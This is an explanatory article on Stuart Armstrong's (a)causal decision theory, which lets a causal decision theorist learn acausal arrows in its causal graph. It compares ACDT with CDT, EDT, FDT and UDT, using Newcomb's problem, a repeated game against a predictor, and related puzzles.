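# ACDT: Stuart Armstrong's proposal for a causal decision theory that learns acausal links

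## Why causal decision theory keeps playing against a good predictor

ACDT, short for (a)causal decision theory, is a proposed rule for making choices in a world that contains good predictors of those choices. It modifies causal decision theory (CDT), the rule that an agent should pick the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and philosopher formerly at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted ACDT on 15 January 2020 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. He proposed it in response to a small game he had posted the day before, in which a CDT agent repeatedly loses to a predictor but never stops playing.

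A decision theory selects an act based on what an agent believes and wants. Most theories in this debate tell the agent to maximise expected utility, which means weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results, and choosing the act with the highest total. They differ over which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act, so it favours the act that is the best evidence of good outcomes. According to Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, EDT evaluates an option by its evidential connections to outcomes, while causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates it by the agent's beliefs about its causal connections to them. The two theories usually agree, but they disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

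### Newcomb's problem and the cut

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in print in 1969. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses the usual sums. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-box") or only box B ("one-box"). A very accurate predictor, which Armstrong and many others call Omega, has already put the million in box B if it predicted one-boxing, and left the box empty otherwise.

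An EDT agent one-boxes because taking only box B is strong evidence that it contains the million, and taking both boxes is strong evidence against. If the predictor is right with probability q, the agent values one-boxing at $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing at $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − q). The predictor can therefore be far from perfect, since the agent prefers one-boxing whenever q is above 0.5005.

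A CDT agent two-boxes. It assigns some probability p to the million being in the box, and nothing it does now can change what is in there. One-boxing is therefore worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

A causal graph, a diagram of variables (nodes) joined by arrows from causes to effects, makes the CDT agent's reasoning easier to examine. In Newcomb's problem, one node can represent the agent's decision process. An arrow runs from it to the decision node, the variable that the agent sets by choosing. Another runs to Omega's prediction, because Omega predicts by modelling how the agent thinks. The prediction determines the contents of box B, and the contents and the decision together determine the payout. No arrow joins the decision to the prediction, and the two match because the agent's decision process causes both.

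Before comparing its options, a CDT agent removes all the arrows into the decision node. Armstrong's *ACDT* (2020) identifies this cut with the "do" operator from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's book *Causality*. The operation makes sense in ordinary cases. A falling barometer needle is evidence of a storm because air pressure affects both, but if someone pushes the needle down by hand, its position is no longer evidence about the weather. The cut treats the agent's choice like the position of the needle pushed by hand. The agent keeps any information that had already reached it along the removed arrows, but the calculation treats its choice as having no causes, so Omega's prediction stays the same whichever option the agent considers.

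One-boxers' argument that they tend to leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand has not settled the debate. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an influential reply by the philosopher James Joyce, who argues that the CDT agent makes the best of its situation given what is already in the box, while the one-boxer does not. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, also sides with the two-boxers, and Kment counts Newcomb cases as support for CDT. On this view, two-boxers leave with less because they were unlucky in the boxes they were offered, not because they chose badly. A two-boxer who expects box B to be empty would also refuse to pay more than $1,000 to take part, so nobody can use Newcomb's problem as it stands to drain the agent's bank account. A case where the agent could leave without losing anything, but stays and loses money, would be more damaging to CDT.

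### The game against Omega

Armstrong wanted a case of this kind in which CDT's behaviour is more clearly bad than in Newcomb's problem, and which is easier to grasp than Death in Damascus. In that older puzzle, a man must choose a city in which to hide from Death, who has predicted his choice. In Armstrong's game, the player may answer "zero", "one" or "leave". Leaving ends the game without loss. If the player answers "zero" or "one", Omega predicts the answer and compares the two. If they match, the player loses 1 unit of utility and the game repeats. If they differ, the player gains 3 and the game ends.

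Let p be the player's probability that Omega has predicted "zero". After the cut, p does not depend on what the player goes on to say. So:

- answering "one" is worth 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1;
- answering "zero" is worth 3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p;
- leaving is worth 0.

The first two values always add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. The player must assign a probability of at least one half to one of the two predictions, so it expects at least an even chance of winning if it gives the opposite answer. The expected value of that answer is therefore at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Leaving never looks best to the player, but a perfect predictor also foresees the opposite answer and takes 1 from the player in every round.

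Experience does not help. Suppose, in a case Armstrong does not work through, that the player estimates p from how often Omega has predicted each answer. The player starts with an imaginary record of one prediction of each, and says "one" when the record is level. In the first round it says "one", and Omega has predicted "one". The record now has more predictions of "one", so the player says "zero". Omega has predicted "zero", which makes the record level again. After a hundred rounds the player has lost 100 and has a correct tally of Omega's predictions, yet it still expects to gain 1 from the next round. Omega has matched the player's choice every time, but the cut removes the relation between prediction and choice from the calculation, so the player does not take the matches into account.

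Armstrong adds that the same player can readily believe that Omega predicts everybody else perfectly. The timing of the prediction doesn't matter much. Omega could make it after the player has answered, or even while knowing the answer, provided that it does not use that knowledge. The CDT agent misses the link between its choice and the prediction because there is no causal path from one to the other, and making the prediction first is only the most familiar way to ensure this.

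If Omega is imperfect, the player eventually gets out, but may lose many rounds first. If each prediction is right with probability q, a player who stays until it wins collects 3 at the end, after losing 1 in each of an average of q/(1 − q) rounds. The average total is negative once q exceeds 0.75. It is −6 at 90% accuracy and −96 at 99%. These figures follow from Armstrong's payoffs, although his post covers only the perfect and near-perfect cases.

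However, the argument that a CDT agent will keep playing for ever has a gap. The bound of 1 applies only to a single round, and a lost round leads to another. A CDT agent can forecast its own later behaviour, since the cut applies only to the decision it is making now. Let V be what the player expects from all later rounds if it loses this one. The values of "zero" and "one" then add up to 2 + V, so the better of them is worth at least 1 + V/2. A player who thinks the two predictions equally likely, and who expects a long run of losses, has a V far below −2 and prefers to leave at once.

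But this way out is unstable. If the player expects to leave next time, V is zero and one more round looks worth at least 1. A player with even odds and a consistent forecast would therefore never enter a round with more than two further losses ahead of it, so it would lose at most three rounds before leaving. More lopsided beliefs about the prediction would keep it in longer. The agent in Armstrong's calculation loses endlessly because it values its rounds one at a time. A more forward-looking agent can still lose rounds that it could have skipped without loss.

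### Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper contains a one-shot version, which they call Adversarial Offer, that avoids the complication about later rounds. When Oesterheld announced the paper's publication on the Alignment Forum, he said that Armstrong had posted an almost identical scenario. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may purchase one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe her prediction to be 75% accurate.

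Let p0, p1 and p2 be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, a purchase of the first box and a purchase of the second. The first box holds money with probability p0 + p2 and the second with probability p0 + p1. These two probabilities sum to 2p0 + p1 + p2, which is at least 1, so at least one box has an even or better chance of holding $3. A CDT buyer values that box at $1.50 or more, expects to gain at least $0.50, and buys. But the box he picks holds money only when the seller mispredicts him, which happens a quarter of the time. It is therefore worth $0.75 on average, and since he paid $1, he loses $0.25 on average. An EDT agent values each box using that 25% chance, so it declines.

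The buyer has no false beliefs about the seller. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with her that the box is probably empty, and he could have predicted beforehand that he would.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this foresight into a sure loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and is due to make her offer on Tuesday, but on Monday she offers to cancel it for $0.20. The buyer could refuse on both days and lose nothing. But on Monday the CDT buyer treats Tuesday's choice like any other uncertain event in his surroundings, predicts that he will buy at an expected loss of $0.25, and pays the $0.20 to prevent it. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. So, as in Armstrong's game, an agent's forecast of its own later losses affects what it does.

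Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a post he later replaced with a revised argument, gets a similar result from Death in Damascus. While choosing where to hide, the agent can buy a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if it survives. It gives itself a 50% chance of survival, so it buys the bet. Once it has acted, it sees no chance of surviving and sells it back for 0.5, losing 0.5 on the bet.

### Is the fault in the decision theory?

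Several readers of Armstrong's game thought he had blamed the wrong component. One commenter argued that a decision theory maps a model of the world to an action, and that acquiring a good model is a separate task. If an agent never learns that Omega can predict it, its learning has failed. The commenter proposed a test with no stakes, so that no decision theory is involved. An agent of any kind is asked to state the opposite of what it expects Omega to predict, and Omega will foresee the statement. Each time the agent arrives at an estimate of Omega's prediction, the estimate flips. On this account, a sensible CDT agent would notice the loop, conclude that the prediction was undefined, and leave the game.

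The complaint predates the game. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a page from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, includes comments from a reader who held that people's decision theories are fine but that people make mistakes when they formally state problems with high-performance predictors.

Armstrong's answer was that the CDT agent starts with an accurate causal graph and then removes part of it. The graph can include the common cause of the agent's choice and the prediction, and the agent can use it to draw the right conclusions about any other player. But when the agent makes its own choice, CDT cuts the connection between that choice and the prediction. Better data wouldn't help, because it would only improve the agent's knowledge of a connection that CDT then ignores. Armstrong added that the agent would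 do better with a less accurate graph in which its decision caused the prediction.

For CDT in its usual formal statement this seems right, because the cut is part of the rule. The zero-stakes test shows that some questions about one's own predictability have no stable answer, but the derivation above doesn't need one because it works for any value of p. The objection is a stronger challenge to how the failure is labelled than to the result. Someone could move the cut from the decision theory into the world model and call the failure a modelling error, but the agent would still lose the same amount.

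### Rare predictors and coin tosses

Other commenters doubted that any of this mattered, because perfect predictors do not exist and a case where CDT fails has to be very contrived. One reply in the thread was that people constantly predict one another and act on those predictions, with accuracy well short of Omega's. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a seller who is right with probability 1/2 + ε, for any ε above zero, can profit by changing the prize to between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). For instance, if the seller is 55% accurate and the prize is $2.10, the CDT buyer expects to gain at least five cents but loses five and a half cents on average. They also mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that tries to guess its human opponent's next move. By October 2020 it had reportedly played roughly 2.2 million rounds, with 61% more wins than losses.

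That record is decent evidence that people are predictable even when it hurts them, though it is no evidence that many of them follow CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer's better argument is that a seller who can predict CDT agents has a reason to look for them. By contrast, nobody profits from staging Newcomb's problem, so a CDT agent might reasonably ignore it.

If the agent could toss a coin that Omega cannot predict, and did so to choose its answer, playing Armstrong's game would be a good bet, worth 1 in the first round as the agent supposed. But CDT does not tell the agent to toss the coin. The agent expects a coin toss to do no better than the better of the two answers, so its only reason to randomise is to break ties. Armstrong noted that his player is deterministic and would see no use for a source of randomness. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that some agents have no such source. A seller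 who has read a deterministic program's code can predict whatever the program does, and it would be odd to say that such a program cannot follow CDT.

They also consider a buyer who does have a coin and likes to use it when indifferent. Suppose the seller watches for the coin and empties both boxes if she sees it. Randomising then *causes* the boxes to be empty, so a CDT buyer avoids it, and the original argument applies again. This assumes that the seller can detect the coin, but that is hardly a stranger ability than the predictive ability the problem already gives her.

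### Ratifiability

After further reading, the commenter who had blamed the world model returned with a more careful position based on ratifiability. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best to CDT once the agent knows it will make that choice. Two-boxing is ratifiable because an agent who knows it will two-box expects box B to be empty and still prefers to have the extra $1,000. Joyce holds that CDT, properly understood, already requires agents to use all their information, including what they learn from their own inclinations, and to reason their way to an equilibrium before they act. The commenter accepted that Armstrong's example defeats the conventional version of CDT but denied that it defeats Joyce's.

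The refinement probably does not help. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that none of the three options in Adversarial Offer is ratifiable. A buyer who knows he will take one box would rather have the other, and a buyer who knows he will decline thinks that both boxes are probably full, so he would rather buy one. If the buyer can randomise unpredictably, taking each box half the time is ratifiable and makes money. But if the seller fills neither box when she predicts that the buyer will randomise, a buyer who knows he will randomise would rather buy nothing, and again no option is ratifiable.

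Armstrong's game gives much the same result, although neither Armstrong nor the commenter does the calculation. A deliberating player naturally settles at p = 1/2, where "zero" and "one" are each worth 1 and leaving is still worth 0. The player then believes it has an even chance of winning, so it plays, and it loses to an Omega that foresees how it will break the tie.

Oesterheld and Conitzer find one amendment that would stop a CDT agent from buying but let it keep two-boxing. The buyer could hold several probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Both boxes would then look bad, so the buyer would keep his dollar. The same rule would make Armstrong's player leave if its distributions included one on which Omega has probably predicted "zero" and one on which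 Omega has probably predicted "one". Armstrong chose to correct the graph instead, and in *ACDT* the modified agent leaves the game after a few rounds.

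## How ACDT adds arrows to the graph and chooses between graphs

An ACDT agent begins by cutting the arrows into its decision, as a CDT agent does. In *ACDT*, Armstrong adds a step before the choice. The agent allows that its decision may have arrows to any other node, including nodes in the past, and tries to find out which of the resulting graphs is correct. It then picks the act with the best expected consequences in that graph, as a CDT agent would.

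Armstrong takes no position on what an added acausal arrow represents. It could be an influence that runs backwards in time, or stand in for something more complicated, such as a predictor that has studied the agent. The agent takes the rest of the graph as given, and Armstrong told a commenter that ACDT learns only the "acausalish" aspects of its model.

Removing arrows before adding new ones also avoids a technical problem that Armstrong does not discuss. A causal graph cannot normally contain a loop, because every variable in the loop would be one of its own causes. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's decision process to its decision, so adding an arrow from the decision back to the process would make a loop. Once the agent has removed all the arrows into its decision, no arrow out of the decision can complete a loop, so the agent can consider any combination of new arrows.

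In Newcomb's problem, the decision already has an arrow to the payout. ACDT can add arrows from the decision to the decision process, Omega's prediction and the contents of box B. Each of these three arrows can be present or absent, so there are only eight graphs to consider. Seven of them contain a path from the decision to the contents of box B, so the agent can start one-boxing without finding exactly the right arrow. Larger graphs are harder to search, since each additional node that could receive an arrow doubles the number of graphs.

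Armstrong considered a narrower rule, under which the agent could only restore the arrows it had cut, with their direction reversed. This would be enough for Newcomb's problem, because the reversed arrow would run from the decision to the decision process, which already leads to the prediction. He preferred to allow arrows to any node because the agent's decision algorithm is a logical object that might not exist in physical reality. The wider rule also lets the agent consider more models of how the world works.

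### The graphs for three problems

In Newcomb's problem, Armstrong's agent compares the standard graph with one that has an arrow from its decision to Omega's prediction. If it has faced the problem before and tried each option a few times, it will have noticed that the graph with the arrow gives more accurate predictions. In that graph, taking only box B leads Omega to predict one-boxing and put the million in the box, so the agent one-boxes.

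The graph for the game against Omega is similar, with an extra node for whether the game repeats. If the graph has an arrow from the decision to the prediction, Omega predicts whichever answer the agent gives. The agent therefore expects to lose 1 and face another round if it answers, and to lose nothing if it leaves. Armstrong expects the agent to learn the graph with this arrow after a few rounds and then leave.

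His third example is a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy. Two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. With commonly used payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the agent thinks its copy will cooperate with probability q, and that its own choice makes no difference to q, its expected payoff is 3q from cooperating and 1 + 4q from defecting, which is always higher, so it defects.

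The ACDT agent cannot formalise the fact that the two players are identical, but it can notice that they always make the same decision. It then adds an arrow from its own decision to the copy's. Cooperating is now worth 3 and defecting 1, so it cooperates. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the probability that the two choices match is above 5/7, or about 71%.

### How fast the agent learns

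Armstrong gives no figures for the learning step, but an invented example can show how it might work in the game against Omega. Suppose the agent considers just two graphs. Omega's prediction matches the agent's answer with probability 0.5 in the no-arrow graph and 0.99 in the arrow graph. The agent starts out thinking the no-arrow graph is 1,000 times more likely than the arrow graph.

Each loss is a match, and a match is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 times as probable in the arrow graph. By Bayes' rule, each loss therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the arrow graph by 1.98. If b is the agent's current probability for the arrow graph, it expects a match with probability 0.5 + 0.49b. The agent loses 1 on a match and gains 3 on a mismatch, so another round has an expected value of 3 − 4(0.5 + 0.49b) = 1 − 1.96b. This falls below zero once b passes about 0.51.

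| Losses so far | Probability of the arrow graph | Expected value of another round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| 11 | 0.65 | −0.27 |

The agent leaves after 11 losses. This calculation counts only the value of the current round, not what the agent might gain by learning more. The number of losses depends heavily on the starting odds. At 10 to 1 against the arrow, the agent would leave after 4 losses, and at a million to 1, after 21. Armstrong's "few rounds" is therefore right only for an agent that already considers acausal arrows fairly plausible.

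Armstrong has the agent work out which graph is correct and then maximise, but he does not specify what it should do while it is unsure. It could act on the most probable graph or average over the graphs, as the table does. In this game both methods give the same answer, because the arrow graph also becomes the more probable one at the eleventh loss.

In Newcomb's problem, averaging over the graphs and acting on the most probable one can lead to different choices. If the arrow graph is right and Omega is 99% accurate, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing. If the arrow graph is wrong, one-boxing costs $1,000. An agent that averages will therefore one-box once it gives the arrow graph a probability of more than 1 in 980. Starting from odds of 1,000 to 1 against that graph, it needs to see only one correct prediction before it one-boxes, while an agent that acts on the most probable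 graph needs to see 11. One commenter on Armstrong's post argued similarly that someone evenly split between decision theories should one-box because the expected payoff is higher.

### A hidden common cause fits the same data

The example leaves out the true graph, in which the agent's decision process causes both the answer and the prediction. Statisticians call this arrangement confounding. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, illustrates it with the smoking lesion, a standard problem in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Smokers then get cancer more often than non-smokers even if smoking is harmless.

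A common cause and an acausal arrow can produce the same records. Suppose the agent's decision process leads it to answer "zero" half the time and "one" half the time, and Omega reads the process with 99% accuracy. Over many rounds, the answer and prediction will both be "zero" 49.5% of the time, both be "one" 49.5% of the time, and differ in the remaining 1%. If the answer instead determined the prediction with 99% reliability, the percentages would be the same, so observing more rounds would not distinguish the two graphs.

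The two graphs give different results after the cut. Suppose the agent considers answering "one". In the common-cause graph, the cut separates the answer from the prediction, so the agent assigns probability 0.5 to the prediction being "one" and expects to gain 1. In the arrow graph, the prediction is "one" with probability 0.99, and the agent expects to lose 0.96. The cut removes only arrows that lead into the decision, so it leaves the acausal arrow, which leads out of it.

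The result therefore depends on the scoring rule, which Armstrong does not specify. If the agent scores the graphs before cutting them, the common-cause graph and the acausal-arrow graph score equally in every round. An agent that started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the common cause would still have those odds after a million losses. It would then make the cut, expect to gain 1, and play again. If the agent scores the graphs after the cut, the common-cause graph gives a match only an even chance and scores lower than the arrow graph, as in the table. Armstrong mentions the cut and the new arrows before the search for the correct graph, which suggests that he intended scoring to come after the cut. ACDT works as he describes only if the agent scores the graphs in that order or if its prior already favours the arrow.

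Scoring after the cut amounts to treating the agent's own past choices as experiments. A scientist who turns a dial at will and sees a gauge follow it every time concludes that the dial controls the gauge. An ACDT agent reasons the same way about its answers and Omega's predictions. But its answers have earlier causes, and Omega has access to those causes. The arrow the agent adds from its answers to Omega's predictions is therefore false, though it leads the agent to good decisions.

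### Are the extra arrows legitimate?

Armstrong accepts that drawing extra arrows out of the decision may look gratuitous and wrong, but he replies that cutting all the arrows into it was too. A CDT agent can reason about the effects of its actions but not their causes. An acausal arrow restores some of the information that the cut destroyed, in a form the agent can use.

He also argues that ACDT is in a sense more basic than CDT, because people learned from experience that causality exists and what rules it follows. If they had grown up in a world where Newcomb's problem was common, they would have a different view of causality.

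A commenter did not see why causality should be so flexible. The commenter wrote that one could just as conveniently be uncertain about the right decision theory and try several until one gave good results, and would find it easier to believe in an acausal decision theory than in a different causal structure. The commenter added that Omega might reward mistakes, such as by paying only people who believe that 19 + 2 = 20. Someone could "solve" that problem by being unsure of the sum and settling on whichever answer paid best.

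A reply in the thread asked readers to imagine a world that worked like a film plot, where every minor skill a person picked up turned out to be needed later. People in such a "teleological" world would have a different idea of causes, and would probably not think of the traditional CDT agent. This supports the claim that ideas of causality depend on experience, but it does not address the case where Omega offers a prize for believing that 19 + 2 = 20. A better answer is that ACDT selects a graph because it predicts well, and only then considers rewards. Omega's prize would not make the belief about the sum more accurate. Adding the acausal arrow does improve the agent's forecasts of what Omega has predicted, at least when those forecasts are scored after the cut.

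Philosophers had already considered treating accurate prediction as a form of backward causation. The statistician Radford Neal mentions two examples in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). Schmidt argued in 1998 that this is the best way to view Newcomb's problem with a highly accurate predictor, even though Schmidt's scenario has no backward causation in what Neal takes to be the ordinary sense. McKay raised the possibility in 2004 but decided that it brought too many new problems, and instead considered whether someone might be cheating. Armstrong avoids some of these problems by not calling the arrow causal.

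### Priors and other agents' results

An ACDT agent might watch Omega predict hundreds of other players before its own first game, but it can learn from their experience only after it learns that what happens to similar agents is evidence about its own graph. Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), two theories that Armstrong wanted to imitate, instead assume from the start that equivalent agents in equivalent situations get equivalent results.

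Armstrong does not explain how the agent would learn this, and the step is harder than it looks. The agent does not make the other players' decisions, so it has no reason to cut the arrows into them, and a common cause is enough to explain their results. To use those results, the agent has to replace the common cause in their graphs with an acausal arrow in its own.

Even a weak belief that the results apply to it would make the agent leave sooner. In the invented example, suppose the agent has seen Omega predict others with 99% accuracy and thinks there is a 10% chance that Omega predicts it equally well. It would leave after 4 losses instead of 11. If it put the chance above about 51%, it would never play.

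Armstrong calls the agent "somewhat slow and clunky at learning" and suggests two ways to speed it up by changing its prior, the probabilities it gives to the graphs before seeing any evidence. Its designers could ask what evidence would convince them that an accurate predictor existed, and build in a high probability for the arrow given that evidence. Or they could add formal statements about algorithms and the similarities between them, which would bring the agent closer to UDT. With either method, the designers would supply much of what the agent was supposed to discover.

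### Two earlier revisions of the graph

Two philosophers had already published theories that recommend one-boxing by changing the causal graph, though Armstrong's post cites neither. Wolfgang Spohn of the University of Konstanz had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) he argues that causal decision theorists should one-box. He separates the act of taking the boxes from the intention behind it, meaning all the beliefs and desires that lead to the act. If the predictor responds to this intention, the intention causes both the act and the prediction. Intending to take one box therefore helps bring about the million by ordinary forward causation, and an agent with that intention goes on to take one box.

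Spohn simplifies the graph by removing the intention, and this produces a backward arrow. He uses a theorem that says hiding a common cause leaves an arrow between its two effects. This arrow would normally run from the earlier effect to the later one, here from the prediction to the act, and the cut would then delete it. But if the prediction had come after the act, the arrow would have pointed the other way and survived. Spohn sees no reason why timing should matter here, so he always draws the arrow from the act to the prediction. He calls it a "shadow arrow", the trace of a common cause. Armstrong's agent adds the same arrow, but Spohn derives it from a graph in which all the causes run forwards.

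Spohn finds his view even more convincing in the toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 to form, by midnight, the intention to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of illness. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the money does not depend on whether the person drinks. Standard CDT gives no reason to drink at noon, which makes it hard to form the intention honestly. Spohn's agent forms it before midnight because the intention affects the scanner, and then drinks.

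Spohn does not turn every correlation into an arrow. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he advises people with the desire to go ahead and smoke, but he would advise against it if the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking. The same distinction matters in Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Ellery Eells supposed that some earlier factor influences both the intention and the prediction. On that account, an agent who knows its own intention learns nothing more about the prediction from its act, so it should two-box. Spohn reaches one-boxing only because he makes the intention the common cause of the act and the prediction.

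For this to work, the agent must have made up its mind before the prediction, even if it had never heard of the problem. Spohn argues that people often discover through reflection that they were committed all along, but he concedes that this assumption may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that the assumption contradicts the common-sense idea that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. ACDT does not need it, because its agent can rely on the record of matches without knowing what produced them.

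Roland Poellinger, a philosopher then in Munich, made a similar complaint in *Concrete Causation* (2012). He argues that Spohn adds a predisposition to the story and turns decision-making into the discovery of a fixed inclination. His alternative, which he also presented in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* (2013), adds non-causal links to the graph. These links, which he calls epistemic contours, have no direction and connect variables that determine each other one to one, such as two descriptions of the same event.

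Poellinger draws a contour between the agent's act and the prediction of it. When the agent considers an act, the cut removes the arrow from its deliberation to the act but leaves the contour in place. The act then fixes the prediction, the prediction determines what goes into the box, and the agent should one-box. Poellinger treats the prisoner's dilemma similarly. If each prisoner can rely on the other to think the same way, a contour joins their choices and both should stay silent.

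The one-to-one link suits a perfect predictor, while Armstrong's arrow can carry any probability, such as 99%. The arrow also works better if someone interferes with the prediction. Suppose a third party overrides Omega and fills box B. In Armstrong's graph, this breaks the connection between the agent's decision and the box's contents, so an agent who knows about it should take both boxes. If the third party instead set the prediction itself, Poellinger's rules would also fix the agent's act, because they don't allow two variables joined by a contour to be set separately.

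Spohn and Poellinger take the link between act and prediction from the problem description, so their agents can one-box the first time they meet the predictor. Armstrong's agent may have to lose several rounds before it finds the link.

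## How ACDT's choices compare with those of EDT, FDT and UDT

The theories that Armstrong wanted ACDT to imitate also let an agent one-box the first time it meets a predictor. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed timeless decision theory (TDT), and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) later set out a related theory, FDT. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and picks the output that would lead to the best results. Anything else that computes the same function must give the same output.

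Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and it would be silly to imagine one showing a different answer while the other stayed the same. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It includes ordinary causation but not coincidences, such as both calculators happening to be pink.

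A CDT agent intervenes on the node for its physical act, while an FDT agent intervenes on a node for the output of its decision procedure. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, setting that output changes both the act and the prediction, so the FDT agent one-boxes.

An FDT agent needs no experience of the predictor, but it needs a graph showing what depends on its decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares take this graph as given, and say that working it out from observation is "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, agree that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could find out what it needs to know. ACDT tries to address this problem by learning the arrows in its graph from experience.

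Updateless decision theory (UDT) began with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai imagines a program, S, that can read its own code. It receives an input containing all its memories and sensations, and returns an output. To choose the output, it works out what would follow logically from each option, including what would happen in any other program that contains S or something equivalent to it. Dai treats the physical world as one such program. He assumes S has a "mathematical intuition" that can work out these consequences, but doesn't specify how it works. S never rules out possible worlds because of what it has observed, and ignores only those that its output cannot affect.

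Six months later, Dai found a flaw in choosing the output for one input at a time. Suppose Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays each $10 if one chooses A and the other chooses B. If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will choose the same letter, both options look worthless. If it assumes that copy 2 will choose the other letter, both options look equally good, and the two copies may break the tie the same way. Dai's revised agent chooses a whole policy, such as "A if I am 1, B if I am 2", and each copy then follows it.

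### Supposing that a function gives a different answer

If the FDT function returns "one-box", it does so by logical necessity. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent must therefore consider what would happen if a mathematical truth were false. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that there are no good models for this. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, so if FDT recommended two-boxing, the box would both be empty and contain a million dollars. The agent's revised probabilities might also be incoherent, since it would presumably stay certain of the axioms of arithmetic while denying something they entail.

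ACDT mostly avoids this objection because its agent intervenes on an ordinary event, taking a box, in a graph with ordinary probabilities. But the graph may also have arrows leading to the agent's own decision algorithm, and if that node stands for what a fixed algorithm outputs, the agent must again suppose something impossible. Schwarz's alternative would help here. He suggests that the agent could suppose it is the kind of agent who chooses A, which is contingent because some possible agents choose A.

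One of Schwarz's counterexamples to FDT also has less force against ACDT. Someone knows having children would make their life miserable, but believes their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, they would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having children. An ACDT agent has no record of its choices matching its father's, so it has no reason to infer a link between them unless its designers built in a belief about similar algorithms.

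### Predictors and lesions

FDT treats a predictor and the smoking lesion differently because the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion doesn't. The prediction therefore depends on the agent's decision function. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000, avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000, and the probabilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem. A simple EDT agent that one-boxes therefore also refrains from smoking, while an FDT agent one-boxes and smokes.

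Armstrong does not discuss the smoking lesion problem, but it is awkward for ACDT. If the agent scores graphs after the cut, an arrow from smoking to cancer improves its forecasts, just as an arrow from its action to Omega's prediction does. An agent that adds an arrow for every correlation it cannot otherwise explain will behave much like an EDT agent. It might tell the two cases apart by smoking for some reason unrelated to its taste for cigarettes, since Omega would foresee this experiment but whether the agent has the lesion would not depend on it. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather drop the problem, because nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, so the supposed correlation between smoking and the lesion could not exist.

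*postCDT*, another proposal from LessWrong, raises a similar worry when it concedes that its method seems to work mainly by turning CDT into an unmotivated variant of EDT. To handle a prisoner's dilemma between twins, it adds a node that is a common effect of their choices and equals 1 if they match, then treats that value as known to be 1. The twins' choices then stay linked even after CDT cuts the arrows into the agent's choice. This link has no direction, whereas an ACDT agent has to draw an arrow from its own choice to its twin's, and the twin draws the reverse.

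### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to town if the agent will pay her on arrival. She cannot enforce the promise, but she is very good at detecting lies. Yudkowsky and Soares set the fare at $1,000, the cost of being left to die at $1,000,000, and the driver's accuracy at 99%.

Once in town, neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent sees anything to gain by paying. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves them behind. An FDT agent pays. If the driver is equally accurate about payers and refusers, payers lose $10,990 on average, compared with $990,000 for refusers.

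Armstrong writes in *ACDT* that his agent will learn the right graph and pay. The classification by MacDermott and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. They distinguish three kinds of theory: those that condition on a choice, like EDT; those that intervene on it in a graph of physical causes, like CDT; and those that intervene on it in a graph that includes logical dependence, like FDT. Each kind has an "updateful" form, which picks an act given what the agent has observed, and an "updateless" form, which picks a decision rule without using those observations. FDT itself is updateless.

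"Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs" identifies no earlier version of updateful FDT, although it notes a resemblance to Spohn's theory. It builds the graph for updateful FDT by reversing the arrow from the agent's decision rule to its decision. Armstrong had described the same reversal three years before, so basic ACDT seems to belong under updateful FDT.

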